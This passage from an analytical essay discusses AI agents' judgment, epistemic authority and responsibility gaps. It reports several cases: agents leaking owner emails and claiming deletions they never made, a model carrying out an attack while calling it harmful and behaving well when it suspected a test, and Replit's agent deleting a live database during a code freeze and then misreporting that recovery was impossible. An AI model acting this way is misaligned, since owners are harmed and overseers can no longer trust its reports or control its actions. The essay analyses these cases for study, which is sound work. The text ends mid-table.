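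The agents did, however, constantly ask their owners for help, even when told to work independently, and they seldom used the features that would have let them start tasks by themselves. They were much more likely to ask when they were stuck than when they were able to do something unwise. The purchasing agent would presumably have written to the manager if the bank had rejected its password, but the payment went through, so nothing prompted it to write.

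*Agents of Chaos* was designed to find failures, and it gives no failure rates because a single example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Its agents ran on models from early 2026 inside buggy, unfinished software, and some of the problems will have straightforward fixes. Shapira and colleagues think others are more fundamental, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of input and has no reliable way to tell which of them has authority.

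### What good judgment would look like

The agents in that experiment also got things right. One refused to forge an email's sender address and kept refusing when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. The agent that had leaked its owner's emails refused to alter them, even after a researcher pointed out that it was technically able to.

A correct refusal can still rest on bad reasoning. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rightly refused to believe it. But they checked by messaging the owner's chat account to ask whether it was genuine, and accepted a reply that an impostor using the account would also have given. Doug also refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but gave away the owner's private email address while refusing.

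In the most promising case, a small one, a researcher separately asked the agents Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later exchanged work summaries, Doug warned that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira explained why it had complied, accepted the warning, and asked their owner how cautious it should be. Mira had noticed that the right policy was unclear and referred the question to the person entitled to settle it. This happened only once, after the file had been moved, so it is more an example of what to look for than evidence that agents do it.

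Reruns could supply that evidence. The earlier test for responsiveness to reasons changed the facts to see whether the purchasing agent's behaviour changed with them. The Claude incidents suggest making that test harder. A tester should repeat each case many times, because the research model's one good decision turned out to be rare. The company's rule about suppliers should appear hours before the payment as well as just before it, because Mythos 5 mostly obeyed a limit it had just read. The tester should also compare what the agent does with what it says when asked.

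The tests should include some cases in which the agent ought to pay. An agent that always stopped would have passed every test in this section, but it would never buy any parts. Anthropic had worried that training its model to accept failure would make it lazy. The company now thinks the exercises were not particularly to blame, but the risk is real. An agent has to show judgment by treating the cases differently, paying an ordinary supplier promptly and holding back from a doubtful one.

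The agent should also behave well when it has no reason to suspect a test. In the AISI experiments, a newer model, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that someone might be evaluating its alignment. Good behavior when an agent suspects a test shows that it knows the rules, but not that it will follow them at other times.

Finally, an agent needs a way to act on good judgment. Anthropic reran the research model with one addition to its instructions, a command to end the task without penalty if the environment had broken and the model could justify stopping. In every rerun, the model used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Without the command, it had taken hundreds more actions among other people's computers. The early Opus 4.6 had such a command and tried it eight times, but nobody had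 checked that it worked.

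## When an AI system's conclusions deserve to be believed

Two examples suggest that belief in a conclusion should depend on how likely its source is to be right, compared with the person deciding whether to believe it. The argument for epistemic authority assumed instead that a conclusion deserves belief when its source has exercised judgment. But two experienced buyers can weigh the evidence about a supplier with equal care and reach opposite conclusions, so one of them is wrong even though both exercised judgment. A thermometer exercises no judgment, yet anyone who wants to know the temperature of a room has good reason to believe it over their own skin.

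### Believing a source in place of one's own assessment

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, used a comparison of this kind to explain political authority. Roughly, he held that another person has authority over me if I will act better on the reasons I already have by following their directions than by working things out alone. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies the idea to belief. On her account, I should treat a source as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing it than by trying to work out the answer myself. A second version of her condition replaces reaching the truth with forming a belief that will survive my own conscientious reflection. She counts a satnav as an authority in this sense, because a source need not intend to tell anyone anything.

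Zagzebski also takes from Raz the idea of pre-emption, that the authority's belief replaces my other reasons on the question instead of just being added to them. Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority* that the main argument for this is about track records. Suppose the purchasing manager is right 70% of the time about whether the price of a part will rise or fall next month, a forecasting model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34% of cases, and the model will be right in about 79% of those. If the manager always follows the model, she will be right 90% of the time. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right only 80% of the time.

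But her own view is still useful evidence. When she and the model agree, they are right about 95% of the time. If she places a large early order only when she is at least 85% sure that prices will rise, she should order when both she and the model predict a rise, and wait when only the model does. If she discarded her own assessment, she would be 90% sure in both cases and would order both times. Pre-emption therefore gives her the best yes-or-no answer but the wrong degree of confidence.

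Arnon Keren objects that a believer can also suspend judgment, and that disagreement with an authority may be a reason to do so. Zagzebski replies that an authority can recommend suspending judgment too. That is true, but the forecasting model has no information about the manager's disagreement.

Authorities can also lack relevant information. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him that 5,500 feet was enough, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed without knowing whether the instructor had considered the reasons for flying higher.

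Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks this problem is worse with AI systems, because they show no hesitation and their users tend to assume that the system has already taken everything into account. He proposes that people treat an AI system's output as a weighty reason alongside their own. They should withhold or reconsider deference in four circumstances:

- The question falls outside the area in which someone has validated the system.
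- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise they should defer. That makes his view closer to pre-emption with exceptions than he suggests, since a manager who has only a different hunch would have to drop it. The exceptions are sensible, though. If a friend in the trade has told her that a major factory is about to close, she has good reason to doubt a forecast based only on past prices.

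### Authorities, experts and instruments

Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities. Lange agrees, because he thinks authority depends on being reliable and better placed to know, which doesn't require beliefs or an intention to communicate. He adds that if a theory of authority does require beliefs, the apparent authority of some AI systems is a reason to reject the theory.

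Part of the disagreement is about the word "expert". Alvin Goldman, whom Jäger quotes, defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms. Authority is relative to a particular person, so a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish. A system without beliefs couldn't be an expert by Goldman's definition, but it could still be an authority for someone who knows less.

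Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot be experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They grant a system at most weak authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a summary from IBME, a biomedical ethics institute in Zurich. But they argue that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. A radiologist who knows which scans her software misreads is a good example. The proposal is less convincing when the person adds nothing or makes the result worse.

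Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts on narrower grounds. They say it was only meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, and that something might be both an instrument and an expert. This seems right for someone deciding what to believe, because calling a system an instrument or an expert doesn't change how often it is correct.

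In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues that language models cannot be epistemic authorities if they cannot take responsibility or be held accountable. This doesn't follow on Zagzebski's basic account, under which a satnav can be an authority even though nobody holds it accountable. She thinks people can also have a stronger kind of authority, which involves trust between the two parties. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, Baril explains that believing what someone tells us requires trust in their sincerity as well as their accuracy.

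Philosophers also disagree about whether a machine can testify, in the sense of telling someone that something is true. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) describe the standard view that only humans can testify, and a compromise view that devices can give "quasi-testimony" under some conditions. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) defend a version of the standard view, drawing on Brandom's idea that whoever asserts something must be ready to justify it. They argue that a machine that cannot be responsible for its actions cannot take on that obligation, and so cannot testify. They conclude that its output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

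That conclusion is too strong, even by Sparrow and Flenady's own account. They compare AI systems to Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot commits itself to nothing, but Brandom accepts that we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady also accept that a person may be justified in vouching for a machine after watching it perform reliably over time. Output that nobody has vouched for can therefore be evidence, even though it isn't testimony.

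When a colleague tells a manager that a supplier is sound, she can hold him accountable if he is wrong. If a machine produces the same sentence, she depends on whoever judged the machine reliable, and that may be only herself. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, finds a similar difficulty in research, where philosophers largely agree that collaboration depends on trust between people who can be held accountable. This is a good reason to want a named person to answer for a machine's output, but the output is no less likely to be true without one.

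### Checks, track records and bare assertions

The best reason to believe an AI system's conclusion is often that somebody has checked it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released a large body of AI-generated mathematics. One result concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the standard method dates from 1965, runs in every MRI scanner and mobile phone, and takes on the order of N log N operations for N samples. Nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

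On November 24, OpenAI published a 41-page proof that the true minimum has the square root of log N in place of log N, give or take a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of log N. The proof uses the standard theoretical model, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. Going from a thousand samples to a million roughly doubles the logarithm. With the 1965 method, the number of operations per sample therefore doubles too, while at the new minimum it rises by about 41%. (These formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't show how much faster a scanner could run.)

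The proof comes with a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step. Someone outside OpenAI has already rebuilt and rechecked it. Readers still have to trust Lean's checking program and that the formal statement means what the paper says, but they don't have to trust the model that produced the proof, even if everything else it produced was wrong. A check like this justifies believing a conclusion without giving its source any authority.

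Forecasts can't be checked in this way before people have to act on them, so their credibility rests on how earlier forecasts turned out. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. No AI had previously won this forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

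Tying with the professionals doesn't make the bots authorities for them. Jäger suggests that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. But the bots could well be authorities for the purchasing manager, who presumably forecasts less well than a professional.

There is a stronger case for believing Google DeepMind's hurricane model, even over specialists. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares it with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season through September 6. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately,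 by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

The center's forecasters had been using AI models since June 2025, so they could weigh AI forecasts against other models and their own experience. But their forecasts of storm paths that season would have been better if they had copied DeepMind's model. This fits Raz's argument and counts against the idea that authority belongs to the human and machine together. However, the evidence covers only part of one season, and the forecasters couldn't have known in advance which model would be best. The model's record also justifies more authority on a storm's path than on its strength, and none on whether a town should evacuate.

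Some conclusions have neither a check nor a record behind them. As of early October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) listed 188 papers produced by an unreleased OpenAI model. Only some of the results have been formalized in Lean, and OpenAI's notes warn that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." In Sparrow and Flenady's terms, OpenAI has declined to vouch fully for these results. A specialist can read one of these proofs and judge it, but for anyone who can't follow it, the paper is close to a bare assertion.

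The checked papers give some evidence of how reliable the model's unchecked papers are, but the results that someone managed to formalise may not be typical of the rest. It would be better evidence to have a specialist check a random sample of the unchecked papers and count how many hold up.

The purchasing agent's report that the new supplier was sound also came without evidence. The agent could have described its checks fluently, but models' explanations of their own conduct are unreliable, so the manager would have needed to see the company register herself. At the 2026 Lindau meeting of Nobel laureates and young scientists, a panel discussed whether people can trust an AI prediction before anyone understands it. According to *AI Is Changing Science* (Mihai, 2026), the laureates said that trust still comes from testing.

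### Long success as a track record

The hurricane model receives atmospheric data and produces a forecast, but it can't request another satellite image or send a warning. It would rank near the bottom of Safin and Balta's scale of autonomy, yet it has earned epistemic authority over specialists on storm paths. The purchasing agent ranks at the top of that scale and has earned no such authority about suppliers. Operational autonomy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for epistemic authority.

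Long, successful independent work is, in principle, a track record. If an agent has completed hundreds of difficult tasks without correction, ignoring that would be as unreasonable as ignoring a forecaster's past scores. Nothing in Raz's or Zagzebski's account prevents an agent from earning authority in this way. Independent work is also better evidence of the agent's own ability, because if people had corrected its mistakes along the way, the results would reflect the combined ability of the agent and its supervisors.

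But a record of finishing tasks can be very weak evidence that the agent's conclusions are true. Suppose that before the fraud the purchasing agent had bought from 300 new suppliers without trouble. If one new supplier in a thousand is fraudulent, an agent that paid everyone without checking would have had a 74% chance of the same clean record. To show that the agent could recognise fraud, the record would need to include plenty of doubtful suppliers, along with how many of them the agent turned away and how many honest suppliers it wrongly rejected.

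Someone other than the agent must decide which results count as successes. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent reported deleting an email that was still in the mailbox, and a log built from such reports would have counted this as a success. The record must also include failures. On tasks at METR's 50% time horizon, an agent fails about half the time, and someone who receives the finished work needs to know whether it is one of the failures.

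Long tasks build a track record slowly. An agent that spends three days writing a working program produces one result that someone can score, although it may have reached hundreds of conclusions along the way about which sources to believe and which errors to ignore. A forecaster who answers 300 questions in the same time gets 300 scores. If the agent attached a probability to each important conclusion and someone later checked a random sample, three days of work could provide much better evidence of how reliable its conclusions are.

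The record also has to come from cases similar to the one at hand. Success at writing software is weak evidence that an agent can judge a supplier's honesty, and a record may no longer apply once the software firm replaces the model. A record of detecting fraud is a less reliable guide than a record of forecasting hurricanes, because fraudsters look for whatever the agent fails to notice and hurricanes don't adapt to the forecast.

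Finally, the manager needs to know how well she would have done on the same cases. An agent that spots 80% of frauds would be an authority for a manager who spots half of them but not for one who spots 95%. Lange expects few current AI systems to meet his own requirements, which include sustained accuracy in a defined area, continuing checks on reliability, and a way for users to tell when to stop deferring. He thinks some narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

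### Deferring on moral questions

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes a woman called Eleanor who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend and believes him when he says that eating meat is wrong. Hills accepts that Eleanor might now know that it is wrong, but says she lacks moral understanding, which would let her explain why it is wrong and work out what follows for leather shoes or fishing. Hills thinks we need such understanding to act for the right reasons and to justify ourselves to others, and that we therefore have reason not to defer on moral questions even to someone reliable.

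Suppose the purchasing agent advises the manager to drop her old supplier, even though the supplier's workers depend on the contract. If she does and a worker asks why, she can only say that the software recommended it. Even if the recommendation was right, the worker could reasonably feel that nobody had considered the question.

Zagzebski agrees that testimony can't provide moral understanding, but she argues that it can be rational to take a moral belief on authority in the same way as any other belief. Other people can also help us reach moral understanding. Hills's argument therefore counts mainly against accepting a verdict without trying to understand it. If an AI system points out a consideration the manager had missed, and she then weighs it for herself, her understanding could improve. Deference is also easier to justify when someone has to decide quickly or has a stake in the answer.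 A manager whose bonus depends on cutting costs may have good reason to distrust her own view of what she owes the workers. Baril, however, thinks that working out one's own beliefs on such important matters may be part of living well.

*Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), by Sarah McGrath, raises an objection that is harder to answer. McGrath points out that we can test a weather forecaster by waiting for the weather, but have no similarly independent way to test someone's moral judgment. We would have to compare their answers with our own, even though the point of deferring to them is to improve on our own judgment. We would then have neither a proof nor an ordinary track record by which to check an AI system's moral advice.

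People can still get some evidence by testing whether a system gets clear cases right, treats like cases alike and has the relevant facts straight. Failure on any of these would be a good reason not to defer. Zagzebski's second condition suggests also recording how often people still endorse the system's advice after thinking it over. But a system that argues well for a bad conclusion may also influence that later thinking, so people may still endorse the conclusion.

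People already rate AI moral advice highly. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024) asked 299 American adults to compare moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without telling them the source. Participants rated the model's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion et al., 2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column.

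These ratings measure how good the advice seems, and McGrath's objection is that we can't easily tell whether it is good. An earlier experiment shows that advice can seem good when it isn't. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it. Participants' judgments shifted towards whichever advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. All three studies used models that are now old. Newer ones may be more consistent, but that alone wouldn't show that their advice was right.

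In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024) distinguish two accounts of moral expertise, one on which moral experts are epistemic authorities and one on which they are skilled at acting well, and argue that neither can replace the other. People who have one kind of expertise often have the other, but an AI system can have much more of one than the other. In the experiments by Järviniemi and colleagues, Claude Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm a real person and still carry it out. Such a model might give useful advice about an action even though nobody should trust it to take that action.

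In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka objects to handing some decisions to a machine even if it always decides correctly. She argues that a person facing life in prison or the denial of life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for them. The argument concerns who should decide, so a judge who accepts it could still learn from an AI system's advice but could not simply announce the machine's decision.

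### Authority in military targeting

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that AI agents are already positioned to take authority away from people in war. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. She focuses on data fusion, an early step that combines drone video, radar, intercepted messages and other reports into a single picture. It isn't clear how much armed forces use language-model agents for this, but the US defence department's January 2026 strategy calls for developing agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution."

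In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and tells an agent to find out which. With older software, someone had to program such a goal in advance. The agent can interpret the request, redirect sensors, decide which conflicting reports to believe, and judge when it has enough evidence or should ask a person. She argues that this initiative and interpretation move "normative and epistemic authority" from people to the machine. The information the agent includes largely explains why one truck is hit and another is not, so the people nearby no longer exercise the judgment that international proposals on such weapons require.

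Davidovic uses an analogy to argue that what an AI agent chooses to report matters even when a human makes the final decision to strike. A police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, yet the officer's selection of evidence explains why an innocent person faces trial. The comparison is persuasive where the commander sees only the agent's summary. It is weaker where she can look at the underlying images, though she may not have time to check them.

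The same example shows how control over an outcome differs from authority over it. The officer effectively determined who was charged, but had no right to do so. Davidovic defines normative authority as the "right and power" to make morally and legally important choices, and her argument shows only that the power moves. Permission would have to come from someone entitled to grant it, and even then the permission might be unjustified.

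Davidovic's "epistemic authority" also differs from Zagzebski's. She means the right and obligation to form appropriate beliefs, and acknowledges in a footnote that this is not the standard philosophical sense. A commander is still obliged to find out who is in a truck when an agent has taken over that work. Depending on the agent for this information doesn't give the commander a good reason to believe it. The agent would need a record on comparable cases, which is hard to compile in war because often nobody independently establishes who was in a vehicle after a strike. If an agent had identified vehicles accurately in realistic trials, the commander would have some reason to believe its conclusion about which truck held the hostage, but that accuracy would not give the agent the right to decide which truck to hit.

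## Whether delegation can leave nobody responsible

When an agent picks out the wrong truck or pays the wrong supplier, people want to know who is to blame. Today's agents are poor candidates for blame, and the people who built and used the agent may each have a good excuse. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where blaming someone for a harm seems appropriate but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

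### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the problem. He starts from how people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer explains in an operating manual what the machine will do, and whoever then uses it takes over control and responsibility. This applies even to a candle, whose manual is unwritten. If the candle burns normally and the house catches fire, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

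Matthias argues that machines which learn while in use upset this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to an office tower's traffic by trial and error leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lifts will serve the building well in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Nor is the wait a defect, because mistakes are a necessary part of how the system learns.

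Written out, the argument runs:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about what it will do and have enough control over it.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its users cannot do so either.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
5. Therefore, when it does harm in such a situation, nobody is responsible.

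Matthias takes the fourth step for granted. Sparrow (2007) argues for it in *Killer robots*, imagining an aircraft controlled by an AI system that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned, and it had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict its choices, much as parents cannot control children who have left home. The commander accepted a risk, as an artillery officer does when shells may land off target, but unlike the artillery officer, the commander did not choose the target. It is also hard to imagine what punishing the machine would involve. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death.

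Unlike the argument from acting alone, Sparrow's argument relies on the premise that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. But he calls an agent fully autonomous only if its actions come from ends that it has in some sense chosen. The purchasing agent had operational autonomy, but its ends came from the manager, so the premise doesn't excuse her.

Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to fall in a "grey area" between systems whose actions others determine and full moral agents. A responsibility gap requires something in that area that is independent enough to excuse everyone around it, but not independent enough to take the blame. Small children are in the same area, and their independence doesn't automatically excuse the adults. If a parent leaves a three-year-old with an unlocked phone and the child orders cereal, the parent has little control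 over the order but can't reasonably blame the child.

Matthias's argument also fits language-model agents less well than it fits his lifts. A deployed model's weights usually don't change while it works, although its notes and inputs do. A laboratory can therefore test the version it sells and replay a decision many times, as Anthropic did with its security incidents. But nobody wrote the rules the model follows, and nobody can list every email it will read, so neither the laboratory nor the manager can predict every decision.

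### Five things that may be missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that Matthias's argument concerns only blame, and describe three other gaps. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, describes another, which arises when people want retribution and nobody is a suitable target for it.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise from the purchase |
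|---|---|---|
| Blame ("culpability") | Anyone who deserves blame | The manager, the software firm and the laboratory all took reasonable care |
| Answerability ("moral accountability") | Anyone who can explain the decision | The manager cannot tell the old supplier why it lost the order |
| Public answerability ("public accountability") | An official who can explain the decision to the public | The buyer is a city council, and its contractor keeps the agent's workings secret |
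| Duty ("active responsibility") | People who know what they ought to prevent, and are able and willing to prevent it | The firm's engineers think that vetting suppliers is the customer's job, and the customer thinks it is theirs |
| Retribution | A suitable target for the desire to punish | Staff are furious about the payment, but no colleague deserves their anger |

These gaps need different remedies. Good logs could help the manager explain the lost order without showing that anyone was at fault. Insurance could repay the 100,000 dollars but leave the staff as angry as before. This may be why Danaher considers the retribution gap much harder to fill than the gaps discussed before it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share his worry that people who can't find a culprit will scapegoat someone.

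When nobody has been given a duty, someone is often at fault for failing to assign it. If the firm's engineers never asked who would vet new suppliers, and any competent engineer would have asked, they are at fault for not asking.

The purchase can't leave a complete gap in blame or retribution, because the fraudster deserves both. Any gap concerns the company's side of the transaction and the people who supplied the agent.

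### Foresight and the decision to deploy

Someone can be to blame for an accident without having predicted that particular accident. A shopkeeper who leaves a floor wet can be to blame for a customer's fall without knowing who would slip, or when. The manager couldn't have predicted a payment to this fraudster on this night, but she could have foreseen that an agent with a bank account and no rule about new suppliers might pay a fraudulent one.

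Matthias comes close to this reply in a footnote. He grants that a manufacturer can predict a lift's behaviour statistically, but says that statistics don't rule out errors and so don't help to settle who is responsible. That standard is too demanding, since the shopkeeper also has only statistics to rely on.

The harder problem is how broadly to describe the failure. Anyone can foresee that something may go wrong, and if that were enough for blame, everyone would be to blame for every failure. One workable limit is that the description must be specific enough to suggest a precaution other than leaving the agent switched off. For example, "it may pay a supplier nobody has checked" suggests adding an approval step. Under this limit, an organisation may be excused the first time an agent fails in a new way, but not if the agent fails in the same way again.

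Someone can also foresee a harm without being at fault for it. Suppose the manager knew that one new supplier in a thousand was fraudulent, capped the payments, and reasonably judged the savings worth the risk. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller draw a comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They think society can accept such cases if the risk is as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer, because what counts as reasonable care with AI systems is the very question in dispute. They have a point, but some carelessness is obvious even without an agreed standard.

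A second reply traces responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he could have decided not to drive. Similarly, people can be responsible for deploying an agent and for the settings they chose, even if they couldn't control what it then did. In *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, Danaher (2017) quotes Sparrow's objection that this would sometimes make an officer "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". That is a good reason not to treat the officer as though he had ordered the bombing, but he can still be to blame for sending out a weapon that might do it. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without advertising their dangers, though he calls this a different point.

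Tracing can't explain why results seem to matter so much. If two companies deploy the same agent with the same settings and only one loses money, both managers made the same mistake, but most people will be angrier with the one whose company lost money. Philosophers call this moral luck, and it is just as puzzling when two people drive drunk and only one hits someone.

And if deploying the agent was reasonable, there is no earlier fault to trace responsibility back to. Matthias thinks this will be common, because society can't do without learning machines and human supervision is often impossible, sometimes "for economic reasons". But a company that leaves out a check to save money has made a decision it can answer for. The purchasing agent would still have been useful if it had messaged the manager before the first payment to a new supplier.

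### Owing an answer without being at fault

A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window owes the neighbour an apology and probably a new pane, even if no reasonable parent could have prevented it. Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals have a similar connection with the systems they help to build. He calls this connection moral entanglement and argues that it gives them a duty to take responsibility for harm that wasn't their fault. For the software firm, this could mean explaining to the company what the agent did and helping it recover the money.

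Someone can also take on this duty in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens answer Sparrow by proposing that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke instead looks for responsibility in the military chain of command.

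These proposals can close a gap in answerability, because the people harmed know whom to ask, but they don't close a gap in blame. An officer who took every precaution doesn't deserve punishment as a war criminal when a weapon bombs prisoners, even if he signed for it. Moral entanglement also leaves open how much each person owes. The manager, the firm's engineers and the people who trained the model all have some connection with the purchasing agent, but few of them would expect to share the bill equally.

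### Denying the gap, or welcoming it

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no gap, because responsibility is a flexible process that can include new kinds of technology. After the fraud, the company can ask the manager for her reasons, complain to the software firm, and correct or withdraw the agent. If responsibility consists of responses like these, nothing is missing. But the old supplier, which lost an order to a fraudster, may want someone to admit wrongdoing, and correcting the agent doesn't provide that.

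*Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that this dispute repeats an older one about how much emotions such as resentment matter to responsibility. People who follow Strawson will see a gap wherever resentment has no suitable target. People who agree with Schlick that blame is for improving future behaviour will see an agent that needs retraining.

Danaher (2022) has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. The paper is about choices in which moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all, as when a doctor has two patients and one ventilator. People sometimes cope by passing such a choice to someone else, who then has to live with it. Danaher argues that delegating to machines reduces this burden, but only if people accept that some of the resulting gaps are good.

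The idea is humane and would spare some doctors a great deal of distress. But somebody at the hospital still has to choose the machine and approve the rule it follows, which is an earlier and less painful version of the same choice. The argument also doesn't excuse carelessness, such as using a faulty machine to make a tragic choice. Accepting it would also give people who don't want to answer for their decisions a reason to describe more of them as tragic.

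### Many hands

It was hard to assign responsibility within organisations long before machines could learn. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. In an example from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, a partly automated car crashes, and its driver, its manufacturer, two software companies, a standards agency and the drivers whose data trained the system may all have contributed.

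The problem of many hands is easy to confuse with a true responsibility gap, because in both cases the victim gets no satisfactory answer about who is to blame. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether investigators with every log, email and setting would find that anyone had done something wrong. If so, the problem is many hands, and if everyone had acted reasonably, the gap is real. The sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise was a case of many hands, since the inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company. The remedy for many hands is better records and clearer roles, but better records cannot identify a culprit when nobody did anything wrong.

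Many small faults can add up to a harm much larger than any one person deserves blame for, which is partly why List argues for holding the company responsible too.

Agents can bring more people into a task. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents hire people for physical jobs. One agent advertised for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Krook worries that an agent could divide a crime into errands that look just as harmless, so that no worker knows what they are for. In the purchasing example, the agent might have paid someone to photograph the new supplier's warehouse. A worker who honestly photographed a locked door with the right name on it would have helped the fraud.

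### Two deletions

Two real incidents help test the argument for a gap. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything, and his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025).

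The agent also produced a confession, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," but we learn more from Replit's design. The draft and live versions of Lemkin's application shared one database, so an agent working on the draft could destroy live data. Replit's software also had no way to enforce a freeze, so only the agent's compliance with Lemkin's instructions protected the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the product was at fault. In a post that NDTV reproduces, he called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He promised a refund and an investigation, and Replit began separating draft and live databases that weekend. TechTarget reports that he also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Those documents mattered because, as The Stack found, Replit's own instructions said a rollback would restore changes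 to the database.

The second incident happened inside Amazon in December 2025. It interrupted Cost Explorer, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and another had been "small but entirely foreseeable".

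Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. PC Gamer reports that Amazon also said Kiro "requests authorisation before taking any action" and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also disputes the other outage, which it says happened outside AWS.

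| Party | What they set or decided | What they knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
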